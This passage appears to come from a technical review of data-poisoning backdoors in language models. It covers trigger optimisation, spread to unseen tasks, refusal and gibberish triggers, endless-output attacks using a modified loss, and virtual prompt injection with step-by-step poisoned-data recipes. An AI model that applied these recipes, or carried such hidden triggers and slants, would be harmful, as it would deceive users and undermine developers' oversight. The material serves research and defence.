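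Without the trigger, the poisoned models mostly performed like unpoisoned ones, but the smaller FLAN-T5 model's accuracy on negative reviews fell from 94.5% to 88.9%. The learned tokens were ordinary English words. A noun unrelated to the sentence before it is not hard to notice at the end of 40 different texts, though Qiang and colleagues call the tokens imperceptible.

A more serious gap in the evidence is that Qiang and colleagues don't report how unpoisoned models respond to the learned token. The algorithm searches for a token that already pushes the model towards the target answer, so some of the effect could exist before any poisoning. A handcrafted trigger needs this baseline too, but it matters more when the algorithm has selected the trigger for this effect.

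The linear model also suggests that optimizing the trigger may work against optimizing the choice of examples. A token that already makes "positive" more likely lowers the loss on the poisoned example, so training changes the trigger's weight less. Wan and colleagues' rule selects texts where the model is furthest from the target answer, whereas Qiang and colleagues' trigger brings it closer. An attacker who used both might gain less than the separate results suggest, though neither group tried the combination.

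### Triggers for models the attacker cannot inspect

Calculating gradients requires access to a model's weights or to a service that returns gradients. Qiang and colleagues assume the attacker can get gradients from the victim's model, which a crowd worker usually can't. An attacker without this access would have to find the trigger on another model and hope it also works on the victim's.

Qiang and colleagues tested transfer between models in one direction. They found a trigger token using the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 and used it to poison the 13-billion-parameter version, where it was more effective on film reviews than in the smaller model. A token found with one set of film reviews also worked on another. But the two LLaMA2 models have the same design and similar training, and Qiang and colleagues report no transfer between LLaMA2 and FLAN-T5.

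Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of wider transfer in *Wolf Hidden in Sheep's Conversations*. They optimized a trigger on Llama 3 8B and used it to poison that model and three from other developers. It had a higher ASR than a randomly sampled trigger on all four. A random trigger is a weak comparison, so this doesn't show that the optimized one would beat a well-chosen phrase. Optimized text also sometimes succeeded on models they hadn't poisoned, which supports the concern about Qiang and colleagues' missing baseline.

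Poisoned examples seem to transfer less reliably than triggers. Muhamed and colleagues tested the sets that SAILS had selected for Llama 3 8B on nine other models. The best of ten SAILS sets beat the best of ten random sets on six of the nine models for refusals, six for harmful compliance, and four for the destructive command. These results are not much better than chance. Picking the best of ten also presumably requires testing each set on the target model, which an outsider can't do.

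An attacker who can fine-tune the target through a paid service doesn't need its weights, because SAILS uses only the results of each trial. Muhamed and colleagues showed this with Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI. After 200 trials, SAILS found a pair of poisoned examples that reached an ASR of 72% when mixed with 200 clean ones. The best of 200 random pairs reached 46%, and the average random pair reached 16%.

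### When optimization is worth the effort

The simple triggers described earlier often leave little room for a learned trigger to improve on them. Raghuram and colleagues' plain three-word phrase almost always worked on film reviews, though with more than four times as many poisoned examples as Qiang and colleagues used. With only 40 examples and two epochs, a good choice of token made a large difference on FLAN-T5. Qiang and colleagues' results show only that a learned token beats poor handcrafted triggers, because they didn't compare it with stronger ones, such as a well-placed phrase or a replaced instruction.

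The choice of examples matters most when there are few of them, so Muhamed and colleagues deliberately used the smallest number of poisoned examples that had any real effect. In a test where they planted a preference for one expensive product in a shopping agent, the best of 750 random sets reached 84%, and SAILS raised this only to 91%. An attacker who can contribute a few dozen more examples may get the same benefit by adding them. Souly and colleagues' experiments, in which the ASR rose steeply over a few dozen examples, suggest that this would often work.

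Each trial in the smaller tests took about three minutes on one high-end graphics processor, so 1,500 trials take about 75 hours, which Muhamed and colleagues estimate would cost roughly $75 to $150. Knowing enough about the victim's setup is harder, because the trials are informative only if the attacker's model and clean data are similar to the victim's. They also found that small trials can guide larger attacks. A scorer trained on the small tests, plus about ten full-scale trials, chose sets that reached 80%, 69% and 58% for the three behaviours in longer training with 900 to 1,000 clean examples, compared with 20%, 29% and 34% for the average random set.

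Testing with randomly chosen poisoned examples overestimates how many a model can tolerate, because an attacker who chooses them carefully may need fewer. Four randomly chosen examples produced refusals on 4% of triggered requests on average, while four well-chosen ones produced refusals on 72%.

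## Spread from poisoned tasks to tasks that were not poisoned

Most of the experiments so far tested a backdoor on the kind of text the attacker had poisoned. But an attacker who can poison only a few of a model's training datasets would want the trigger to work in every task the model can do. Wan and colleagues ran two experiments on whether a trigger also works in tasks that were not poisoned. One used tasks that ask for a favourable or unfavourable judgement, and the other used tasks of every kind.

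### How a trigger can reach a new task

Suppose an attacker adds a person's name to hostile film reviews and labels them "positive". The model can lower its loss on these examples in two ways. It can learn to print the word "positive" when the name appears in a film review, or it can learn to treat the name as strong evidence that a text is friendly. Film reviews cannot show which of these it has learned, but other tasks can. If a user submits an abusive message containing the name and asks whether it is a threat, "positive" isn't a possible answer. A model that has only learned to print the word has nothing to apply, while a model that reads the name as friendly will tend to answer "no threat". (Xu and colleagues' transfer tests, which counted only the original label word, couldn't detect a change of this kind.)

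A poisoned model plausibly learns to read the trigger name as friendly, because related tasks depend on the same internal features. Judging a review and spotting a threat both require estimating how hostile a text is, and a model can use one estimate for both. Instruction tuning relies on this sharing, and Wan and colleagues describe their attack as exploiting this strength. The explanation is an inference, because they measured the models' answers and not their internal representations. If it is right, a trigger should spread most easily between tasks that need the same judgement. It should also spread further when the attacker poisons several tasks with different label words, because only the shared feature lowers the loss in all of them.

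### Thirteen unseen tasks

In the first experiment, Wan and colleagues fine-tuned Tk-Instruct models on ten datasets of about 500 examples each. Five were for sentiment and five for toxicity, which covers insults and other abusive language. They poisoned three of the sentiment datasets and two of the toxicity datasets and left the other five clean. The main runs used between 20 and 400 poisoned examples with false labels, divided evenly among the five poisoned datasets.

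Wan and colleagues then tested the models on thirteen datasets that had not appeared in training. Four were for classifying sentiment in tweets and in reviews of products and food. The other nine were for detecting toxicity, such as threats, obscenities and attacks on someone's identity. The researchers inserted the trigger into texts whose correct label was unfavourable and counted how often the models gave the favourable label, such as "positive" or "no threat".

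With enough poisoned examples, the models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters misclassified an average of nearly 100% of these texts across the thirteen datasets. The smaller model's misclassification rate varied between runs, but its average over three runs rose almost steadily with the number of poisoned examples. Accuracy on ordinary texts didn't change. A company that used such a model to moderate comments would therefore let through almost any threat that mentioned the name.

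The trigger in these runs was the name of a fictional spy, which Wan and colleagues chose arbitrarily. They also tried a film title, a brand of phone, the name of a research conference and a phrase that calls an actor talentless. All of them worked to a substantial degree, and some did about as well as the spy's name. The insult's success is the most surprising, because the model had to learn that a negative phrase signals a positive text. Wan and colleagues conclude that about a hundred examples can overwrite what a model learned about a phrase in pretraining. In the linear model from earlier, a negative phrase starts with a lower weight, but training keeps pushing that weight up strongly until the classifier changes its answer.

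The attack also worked when Wan and colleagues trained the model to treat the spy's name as unfavourable, with a misclassification rate of 81%. Someone could use this version to make a moderation tool flag harmless posts about a person or a company.

Because Wan and colleagues poisoned both sentiment and toxicity datasets, each of the thirteen test tasks was closely related to a poisoned one. The results show that a trigger spreads between sentiment datasets and between toxicity datasets, but not how much poisoning film reviews alone would affect threat detection. Even when a related task had been poisoned, randomly chosen poisoned examples worked much less well on the toxicity tasks, as the comparison of selection methods showed.

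### The same question about other reviews

Raghuram and colleagues studied a smaller shift, from one type of review to another. They poisoned only short film reviews, then tested the backdoor on full-length film reviews, restaurant reviews and product reviews, using the same question about sentiment each time. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent for one three-word trigger phrase. Except where stated, the model is the 80-million-parameter FLAN-T5 and the poison is 181 correctly labelled examples.

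| Attack | Short film reviews (poisoned) | Full-length film reviews | Restaurant reviews | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning, phrase at the end | 9.9 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Phrase at the end | 99.2 | 72.9 | 85.0 | 77.5 |
| Phrase at the start | 93.2 | 67.1 | 59.9 | 83.4 |
| Phrase after the tenth word | 84.9 | 40.6 | 38.4 | 33.6 |
| Phrase at a random sentence boundary | 97.4 | 23.1 | 26.2 | 30.5 |
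| Phrase at the end, 780-million-parameter model | 99.6 | 34.6 | 36.6 | 36.7 |
| Phrase at the end, 17 falsely labelled examples | 100.0 | 96.9 | 98.2 | 94.4 |

A backdoor's success on the type of review that was poisoned does not reliably predict its success on other types. On short reviews of films, the poisoned type, a trigger phrase at a random sentence boundary was almost as effective as one at the end, but on the other three types it was only about a third as effective. Similarity of subject didn't predict the results either. With the phrase at the end, the backdoor was weaker on full-length film reviews than on restaurant reviews.

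The falsely labelled poison carried over almost completely, while the correctly labelled poison lost strength despite having about ten times as many examples. With correct labels, the model doesn't have to rely on the phrase alone. To explain a separate result about further training, Raghuram and colleagues suggest that the model may learn the phrase in combination with other words that are common in short film reviews. That would also account for the loss of strength on reviews that lack those words.

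The larger model's results don't fit well with Wan and colleagues' claim that larger models carry poisoned information between tasks more effectively. At 780 million parameters, the backdoor was as strong as in the small model on short film reviews, but less than half as strong on the other types. The two groups used different model sizes, labels and numbers of poisoned datasets, and any of these could explain the disagreement. Model size alone evidently doesn't determine how far a trigger spreads.

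Raghuram and colleagues also poisoned restaurant reviews and full-length film reviews together. Twenty falsely labelled examples were enough for an ASR of 100% on all four types of review, including the two absent from training. With correct labels, the ASR was at least 99.98% on all four. This suggests that poisoning two datasets helps, but those runs also used a different phrase and a different amount of data from the runs in the table.

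### Tasks of every kind

Wan and colleagues' second experiment had a much broader goal, which was to make the model fail at any task when the trigger appeared. They used 756 training tasks and 119 test tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions. The test tasks belonged to categories that were missing from training, such as writing titles or deciding whether one sentence follows from another, so no test task closely resembled a poisoned one.

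A favourable label makes no sense as an answer to a request for a summary, so the experiments used two other kinds of poisoned response. One was a random token from the model's vocabulary, different each time, and the other was the trigger itself. In one poisoned example, the passage contains the trigger, a spy's name. The question asks how often a music society awards a prize, and the response is the spy's name instead of "five years".

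The researchers scored the test tasks by exact match or by ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the output in the same order. They then compared each model's scores with and without the trigger in the test inputs. An unpoisoned baseline model lost 8.1 points when the trigger was added. Models trained to repeat the trigger lost 39.3 points on average, and models trained on random tokens lost 20.0. On question-rewriting tasks, the loss was almost 70 points. Without the trigger, the poisoned model scored 47.4 and the unpoisoned one 46.2, so a loss of 39 points left the poisoned model nearly useless.

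Repeating the trigger as the response probably worked better because it gave the model a consistent output to learn. If the response is a different random token each time, the model can't predict it and can learn at most that the usual answer has become unlikely.

### Output that nobody taught

In the new tasks, models that had learned to repeat the trigger often returned a single character or only the end-of-text marker instead. Their outputs averaged 2.0 characters, compared with 27.3 for an unpoisoned model and 28.3 for the correct answers. The trigger, a spy's name, has ten characters including the space, so at most one output in five could have contained it in full.

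Wan and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. A poisoned response may teach the model both to abandon the task and to write the name, with only the first carrying over to unfamiliar tasks. Testing the same model on new examples from the poisoned tasks would help check this. If it repeated the name there but produced single characters on other tasks, then abandoning the task would have spread without writing the name.

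The drop in score can't distinguish the two outcomes, because a name and a stray letter are both wrong answers to a request for a title. The experiment shows that a trigger can spread to new tasks while the planted response changes. That change matters to an attacker who wants a particular output, such as a brand name or a link, but not to one who only wants the model to fail. It also means that a developer who investigates strange outputs may find no sign in them of what the attacker wrote in the training data.

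### Many tasks or many examples

An attacker with a fixed number of poisoned examples can concentrate them in a few tasks or spread them across many. Wan and colleagues kept the total at 756 examples and varied only the number of tasks they were spread across.

| Tasks poisoned | Poisoned examples per task | Average loss of score with the trigger (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 378 | 10.6 |
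| 18 | 42 | 8.0 to 43.5 in different runs |
| 36 | 21 | 42.9 to 46.0 in different runs |

When Wan and colleagues poisoned two tasks with hundreds of examples each, the attack had hardly any effect on unseen tasks. Poisoning 36 tasks produced nearly the full effect every time. Poisoning 18 sometimes worked as well and sometimes failed completely. This may depend on how varied the tasks were, which the researchers chose at random. In another test, five poisoned examples per task still caused an average loss of 38.8 points. Across 36 tasks, that would be 180 examples, less than half the number used in each task of the two-task attack.

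The two ways of lowering the loss explain this pattern well. If every poisoned example is a question about a passage, for example, the model can learn that the name changes the answer to questions about passages. The training data doesn't show whether the same holds for translation. When the poisoned examples come from 36 dissimilar tasks, the name is the only thing they all have in common, so a single rule about the name fits them more simply than a separate rule for each task.

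The result also changes which contributors a developer should worry about. Someone who writes hundreds of poisoned examples for one dataset may damage only that task and its close relatives, while someone who adds a handful to each of several dozen tasks could break the whole model. In the second case, no single dataset would contain enough poison to look unusual, so checking datasets one at a time would be a weak safeguard. Comparing all of one contributor's submissions, or counting a rare name across tasks, might reveal the pattern.

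### Evidence from newer models

Tk-Instruct and FLAN-T5 are both versions of Google's T5, which predates ChatGPT. Work from 2025 and 2026 on newer models has mostly examined a different question, whether the planted behaviour stays confined to the tasks the attacker poisoned.

Sun and colleagues poisoned writing tasks and then checked 50 other tasks for the planted detail, such as a year or an animal, which unpoisoned models never mentioned there. The average rate was low, as reported earlier, and no model exceeded 6.6% in any setting. This does not necessarily contradict Wan and colleagues, because the poison was all in one task, which is closer to their two-task condition than to their successful one. The task itself was also the trigger, so a correctly learned backdoor would not activate on other tasks. *Localize-and-Detect*, an auditing method for this type of poisoning, also assumes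 that the backdoor stays within its task, and it looks for one affected task at a time.

The number of poisoned tasks seems to matter in newer work too. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) studied distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the responses of a larger "teacher". Their attacker adds a bias, such as an advertisement for a shop, to the teacher's instruction data and uses no trigger phrase. When the attacker poisoned one task, 25 examples (0.25% of the data) produced the bias in 69.4% of the teacher's responses to that task and 76.9% of the student's. When the attacker poisoned many tasks, the bias also appeared in tasks the models had not seen, roughly 6 to 29 times as often in the student as in the teacher. These ratios don't show that the bias was common in unseen tasks,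 but they suggest that a developer who tests only the teacher could underestimate how far it will spread.

The strongest recent claim of spread comes from Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026). In *Thought-Transfer*, they poisoned reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, by changing the written reasoning in 1% of the training examples and keeping the questions and final answers correct. In one scenario, they altered the reasoning in chemistry problems so that the model would recommend a certain VPN service when users asked about online privacy. Across their scenarios, they report success rates above 70% on tasks that were absent from training. To make the altered reasoning, they had another model reason about privacy questions while recommending the service, then merged those passages into the chemistry solutions. The training data therefore contained no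 privacy questions, but it did contain reasoning derived from them. The result is still worrying, but a model whose poisoned examples contained only chemistry would have had to generalise much further.

*ShadowCoT* (2025) combines a trigger with a newer model. A version of Mistral-7B that learned the backdoor on algebra problems showed the backdoor behavior on 33.1% of school mathematics problems, and one that learned it on formal proofs showed it on 30.3% of common-sense questions. The attacker also adds modules to the model, which someone who only contributes training data can't do. *Rethinking Reasoning*, a 2025 survey of backdoors that work through a model's reasoning, concludes that such attacks generally transfer poorly between tasks.

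The evidence that a trigger phrase can spread to unrelated tasks through poisoned data alone still comes mostly from T5-era models. Chat models could be more vulnerable because they generalise better, or less vulnerable because they are better at telling tasks apart. Sun and colleagues' low rates fit either possibility, since their design gave the model no phrase to generalise from. Repeating the comparison between two and 36 poisoned tasks on a chat model would be more informative and need not take much computing time. Each of Sun and colleagues' adapter runs, with about 1,000 training examples, took roughly half an hour on one GPU.

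## Triggers that cause refusal or unusable output

Some backdoors stop people from using a system instead of giving them wrong answers. Security researchers call this denial of service. When the trigger appears, the model may refuse a reasonable request, write gibberish, or keep writing until it reaches the operator's length limit. Wan and colleagues' attempt to make a model fail at every task is one example.

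A refusal or a page of gibberish mainly hurts the person whose prompt contains the trigger, so an attacker has to get the trigger into other people's prompts, either by choosing a phrase they will use or by hiding it in a document the model will read. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that a publisher could put a trigger in its own web pages so that a chatbot couldn't write a usable answer from them. Output that doesn't stop hurts the operator, who pays for the computing, and other users, who wait longer, so an attacker can type that kind of trigger into their own prompt.

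Each failure needs its own measure. For refusals, researchers can ask another model to judge. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, GPT-4o classified each response as a refusal or as compliance. For gibberish, the usual measure is perplexity. If a judge model gives the K tokens of a response the probabilities p₁ to p_K, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K)^(−1/K)

Zhang and colleagues count a response as gibberish if its perplexity is above 100, which means the judge model gave a typical token a probability below 1%. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 have a perplexity of 100. For output that doesn't stop, researchers count tokens. None of these measures can replace the others. A polite refusal has a low perplexity, and so does a word repeated ten thousand times, because each repetition is easy to predict.

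### Empty answers and fixed strings

The simplest way to deny service is to make the model return nothing. Xu and colleagues tested this by keeping their rewritten task instruction as the trigger and replacing the answers in the poisoned examples with empty responses. They describe the attack success rates as high for FLAN-T5, LLaMA2 and GPT-2 on all four of their datasets. This is unsurprising because an empty response is a single token, the end-of-output marker, and is no harder to learn than the one-word labels in their main experiments. But the attack is no longer clean-label, and anyone reading the data would see questions without answers.

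Xu and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 to answer with a fixed string. Two of the strings were short hostile sentences, with ASRs of 92.8% and 95.8%. The other two were the MD5 codes of those sentences, which look like random characters, with ASRs of 95.4% and 93.8%. Xu and colleagues counted a code as a success if the first 10 of its 32 characters were right. An unpoisoned model would almost never produce those 10 by chance, since there are about a trillion possible sequences. A model can therefore learn the start of an output that resembles nothing else in its training data. A refusal message should be much easier to learn, since chat models already write such messages.

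### Refusals in the BackdoorLLM benchmark

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested refusals directly. It is a benchmark, a common set of models, tasks and training procedures that lets researchers compare attacks under similar conditions. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes it as one of the first benchmarks for backdoors in large language models. It covers four kinds of attack: poisoning the training data, editing the weights, manipulating the model's internal activations, and tampering with the worked examples of reasoning in a prompt. The researchers ran more than 200 experiments with eight attack methods and six model architectures, and tested seven defences.

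They assume an attacker who trains the model and then publishes it for others to download, so an outside contributor would probably achieve less.

The refusal test used 500 training instructions and 200 test instructions from Alpaca, a public set of instruction–response pairs. In the poisoned examples, a fixed refusal message replaced the normal response. Adapters for four chat models were trained for five epochs on a mix of poisoned and clean examples. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent for five triggers.

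| Trigger | Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 2, 13 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion | Mistral, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up word at a random place | 94.5 | 91.5 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| Phrase naming a topic, at the start | 99.0 | 90.9 | 93.4 | 92.4 |
| Phrase giving the year, at the start | 54.9 | 93.3 | 45.2 | 58.3 |
| One of the three, chosen at random | 89.9 | 92.7 | 90.6 | 95.9 |
| All three together | 82.2 | 82.2 | 89.6 | 87.8 |

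The backdoors cause almost all of these refusals. Unpoisoned models refused at most 1.25% of the triggered prompts, and the poisoned models refused at most 3.5% of prompts without a trigger.

The phrase giving the year was much weaker than the other triggers on three of the four models. Li, Huang and colleagues cite its 93.3% result on the larger Llama 2 as evidence that subtle triggers can reliably cause refusals, but that model is the exception. Based on a different task, they suspect that numbers are too indistinct in meaning to make good triggers, which doesn't explain the exception.

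The year phrase seems to have worked better when the model learned the other two triggers as well. On Llama 3, it succeeded 45.2% of the time when learned alone. The combined rate for the three triggers was 90.6%, so if the test prompts used them equally often, the year phrase succeeded at least 72% of the time, even if the other two never failed. The difference would fit Sivapiromrat and colleagues' finding that triggers can strengthen one another, but it could also be chance, since the benchmark gives one figure per setting without a range. Putting all three triggers in every prompt worked less well than the made-up word alone on all four models, which also suggests a good deal of noise.

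According to the TrojAI report, the benchmark gave some indication that larger models are more vulnerable to certain backdoors. The refusal results don't support this for Llama 2. The 13-billion version has the higher average over all five triggers, 90.1% against 84.1%, but only because of the year phrase. Without it, the smaller model is slightly ahead. (The benchmark's own table gives the smaller model's average as 92.09%, which doesn't match the five figures.)

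The made-up word's success is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' result that a rare token almost never made a model give a fixed sentence. One likely reason for the difference is the share of poisoned examples in the training data. Liu and colleagues poisoned 1% of their data, while poisoned examples made up half of the only mixture that Li, Huang and colleagues describe fully, which was for a different behaviour. A smaller share of clean examples does less to counteract the poisoned ones.

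### How a model stops writing

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, including the end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of the text. The program running the model stops when the model generates this token or the output reaches the operator's limit. If the end-of-sequence token had the same probability q at every step, the output would average 1/q tokens, so a probability of 1% would give about 100 tokens. For a 50% chance of reaching 16,384 tokens, GPT-4o's output limit, q would have to be about 0.004%.

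In instruction tuning, an end-of-sequence marker normally follows every response, so training raises the marker's probability at the point where an answer is complete. If an attacker deletes the marker from the poisoned responses, those examples no longer teach the model to stop. They don't teach it to continue either, because the training text ends there and the loss doesn't depend on what the model would have written next. Whether the model stops can then depend on what it learned from earlier training and from the clean examples.

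In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) removed the end-of-sequence marker from otherwise ordinary responses in 1% of the training data. Triggered output stayed at its usual length of 100 to 150 tokens in three of the four models and grew only in Mistral, from 125 tokens to 2,843. To make output reliably continue far past its normal length, an attacker also has to train the model to keep generating text.

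### One long example

Someone who only supplies text usually can't remove the marker, because the developer's training software adds it. Gao and colleagues therefore looked for an attack that works even when the marker is present. They first gave seven unpoisoned models 125 requests for very long output, such as repeating a word thousands of times, counting to a large number or writing a long article. The models refused or stopped early, and their outputs averaged fewer than 2,000 tokens. Gao and colleagues suspected that the longest responses in a model's fine-tuning data determine this limit.

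One poisoning experiment used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which requires at least ten examples. Nine were clean, and the tenth paired a request to repeat a word many times with a response that filled the 16,384-token output limit. Training for five epochs cost less than a dollar. The models were tested on 100 similar requests with different words and numbers of repetitions. GPT-4o's average output rose from 489 tokens to 16,384, and that of GPT-4o mini, a smaller version, rose from 584 to 16,384. Because the average equals the limit, every test response ran until the service cut it off. On ordinary questions, the length and rated quality of the answers hardly changed.

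The poisoned models repeated whichever word the request named but ignored the requested number of repetitions. When the long example showed another kind of output, the result depended on how regular that output was. Counting always reached the output limit with the training request, but sometimes didn't with a different number. A recursive pattern, a long article and a long program averaged only 396, 1,433 and 157 tokens, even with the training request. When three or five of the ten examples were poisoned, the recursive pattern and counting both reached the limit, but articles and programs still didn't. A model can apparently learn from one example to continue a simple pattern indefinitely, but continuing an article requires new content at every step.

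Any user who asks the model to repeat something triggers this attack, even if they want only twenty repetitions, so the trigger isn't hidden. Gao and colleagues call the attacker a data contributor, but this contributor chooses the whole training file and releases the resulting model, and so has much more influence than an anonymous worker who slips one example into somebody else's dataset. One example in ten is also a far larger share than in most experiments on poisoned instruction data, and these results don't show whether a single example among thousands would be enough.

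### Endless output on a trigger

For a backdoor that any prompt can activate, Gao and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the fine-tuning and publishes the finished model. They used a short phrase as the trigger, poisoned 1% of the Alpaca data and tried two methods. In the first, the poisoned response is a short piece of a pattern with no natural end, such as a repeated word or a count, and the end marker is missing. In the second, the response is ordinary text without the marker, but the attacker changes the loss. If q₁ to q_K are the probabilities of the end marker at the K positions in a response, then

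loss on a poisoned example = ordinary loss + λ × (log q₁ + … + log q_K) / K

The logarithm falls without limit as a probability approaches zero, so training pushes the marker's probability down at every position. The constant λ sets the strength of this push. The table shows the average output length in tokens on triggered prompts from one of the two test sets.

| Model | No poisoning | Marker removed | Marker removed, repeated pattern | Marker removed, changed loss |
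|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 135 | 135 | 4,485 | 16,384 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 117 | 107 | 4,276 | 13,658 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 153 | 152 | 8,349 | 15,566 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 125 | 2,843 | 9,636 | 16,384 |

Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote between 96 and 164 tokens on average, and their quality scores stayed within 0.1 of the unpoisoned models' scores on a ten-point scale. The pieces of pattern could be very short, and for repetition, any piece longer than about five tokens gave the full effect.

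The changed loss accounts for most of the second method's effect. On the smaller Llama 2, it produced 14,824 tokens even with the end marker left in the poisoned responses. When λ was 0.001 instead of 1, triggered output fell back to 130 tokens. An outside contributor can't change the loss, so only someone who runs the training can use the most effective version.

Someone who can only contribute training examples faces fewer limits when the model acts as an agent that runs programs or operates websites. Gao and colleagues trained two Llama 2 models to answer triggered programming requests with code that loops forever. With 1% of the data poisoned, every triggered request produced such code, and the models solved about as many ordinary programming problems as before. Attacks that froze a command line or made the agent keep retrying a broken purchase button succeeded at least 90% of the time,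 but with 20% of the data poisoned. Gao and colleagues describe an attacker who controls the fine-tuning, but the programming attack used ordinary training and complete responses, so it seems to require only the ability to submit examples. Limiting the length of the output wouldn't prevent it, because the harmful program is short.

### Gibberish planted in pretraining

The best evidence on gibberish triggers comes from pretraining, where an attacker publishes text online and waits for a developer to collect it. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They poisoned 0.1% of the data with imitation chats in which the user's message contained a trigger and the reply was random characters. They then trained the models into chatbots, first on model responses and then on preferences between responses. The chatbots wrote gibberish for up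 to 100% of requests that contained the trigger. Without the trigger, they were no more likely to write gibberish than unpoisoned models. The effect was still measurable when only 0.001% of the data, or about a million tokens, was poisoned.

Souly and colleagues tested whether it takes more poisoned documents to backdoor a larger model by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The rest, which all came from the two smallest sizes, were trained on half or twice that amount. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents raised the perplexity of triggered output by more than 200, but 100 were not enough. A rise of 50 already means visibly damaged text. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the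 training data.

In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. But those experiments planted other behaviours, so the figure of 250 from pretraining doesn't transfer to instruction data. The pretraining documents also averaged 1,680 tokens, far longer than a typical instruction–response pair.

Random text may also teach a model more in these documents than in a short response. Wan and colleagues' poisoned responses each contain a single random token. Hundreds of random tokens in a row give the model many more chances to learn to spread its probability over many tokens, which makes its output gibberish. A contributor of instruction data could also write long random responses, but a reviewer would notice them immediately.

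Almost anyone can put text on the web that may end up in pretraining data, whereas developers often check and curate their instruction data, as Zhang and colleagues point out. But a backdoor planted through instruction data has less later training to survive. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their gibberish backdoor, planted in pretraining, would survive the training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that it might, at least in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

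### Easier to plant

Anthropic, a partner in Souly and colleagues' study, wrote in its summary of the results that earlier work had found it harder to plant backdoors that produce vulnerable code or bypass safety rules than ones that cause denial of service. Zhang and colleagues' experiments support this. Their gibberish backdoor survived later training, but one meant to unlock harmful answers did not, though both poisoned 0.1% of the data.

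In *BackdoorLLM*, refusal backdoors succeeded 82% to 90% of the time, depending on the model, while backdoors that slanted the tone of an answer succeeded 33% to 57% of the time. Both ranges are averages over the same five triggers. Refusal is simpler to learn because the same message works for every request, whereas a slanted answer has to address the request and also carry the slant.

Other experiments show that refusals aren't always easy to plant. In Muhamed and colleagues' tests with two to five poisoned examples, randomly chosen sets planted refusals far less often than harmful compliance or a destructive command. Their examples taught the model to refuse many kinds of ordinary requests, which may conflict more with its earlier training than a single fixed message does. Wan and colleagues' attack on unseen tasks also failed when only two tasks contained poison. The strongest evidence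 that denial of service is easier to plant comes from experiments that planted gibberish during pretraining, and the researchers chose gibberish partly for practical reasons. Anthropic explains that researchers can measure gibberish directly in a pretrained model, but must fine-tune the model further to test reliably for something like vulnerable code.

### Easier to notice

Once someone supplies the trigger, gibberish and endless output are obvious. An operator can detect them automatically by measuring perplexity or counting tokens. A lower cap on output length would limit the damage from long output, but it would also cut off legitimate long answers. Gao and colleagues note that providers have instead been raising their caps, from 4,096 tokens for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16,384 for GPT-4o. At the higher limit, each repetition request to the poisoned GPT-4o produced about 33 times as much text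 as before, and computing costs rise roughly in proportion.

The poisoned examples can also be easy to spot. A reviewer who sorted the training responses by length would find the empty answers at one end and the 16,384-token repetition at the other. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender because the attacker must choose the poisoned examples before the defender inspects the data and the trained model.

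Refusals are harder to spot than unusable output because they are fluent and short, and chatbots sometimes refuse harmless requests without any backdoor. A user who gets one may blame an overcautious developer and rephrase the question. If the new wording leaves out the trigger, the model answers normally and the user has no reason to report the refusal.

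## Hidden instructions that act on a chosen topic

A model can give a full, fluent answer that an attacker has slanted in advance, and a user has even less reason to suspect such an answer than a refusal. Yan and colleagues studied this in an attack they call virtual prompt injection. The attacker chooses a class of inputs, called the trigger scenario, and an instruction, called the virtual prompt. When a user's request falls within the trigger scenario, the model answers as if the user had also typed the virtual prompt.

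Let X_t be the set of instructions that fit the trigger scenario, and p the virtual prompt. If x ⊕ p means the instruction x with p added to the end, the attacker wants a model M that behaves as follows:

M(x) = response to x ⊕ p, if x belongs to X_t

M(x) = response to x, otherwise

Nobody can list every possible question about a topic, so the attacker defines X_t with a short description, such as any discussion of a certain politician. The paper's printed formula omits the subscript t, so, read literally, it would apply the virtual prompt to every instruction.

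Ordinary prompt injection puts a malicious instruction into the model's input, either typed by the attacker or hidden in a document the model will read, so anyone who inspects the input can find it. In virtual prompt injection, the input contains only the user's own question. Yan and colleagues add that a dishonest developer might prefer virtual prompt injection to writing a biased instruction into the system prompt, which can leak to users or turn up in a review of the logs.

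### How a model learns an instruction it never sees

The attacker makes the poisoned examples in three steps:

1. Collect varied questions about the topic. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT write them.
2. Add the virtual prompt to each question and have a capable "teacher" model answer. They used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model.
3. Delete the virtual prompt and pair each original question with the teacher's answer.

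Suppose the topic were a city's new tram line and the virtual prompt asked for criticism. A question about the route would be paired with an answer that describes it but dwells on the districts it misses, and a question about fares with an answer that calls them high. The answers share a critical attitude but no particular phrase. As with a rare trigger phrase, training can lower the model's loss on all of them with one narrow change, making criticism more likely whenever the tram line comes up.

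Yan and colleagues describe this as the model inferring the function of the missing instruction. Their experiments measure only the model's answers, so they don't show whether it represents anything like an instruction internally.

### Slanted answers and inserted code

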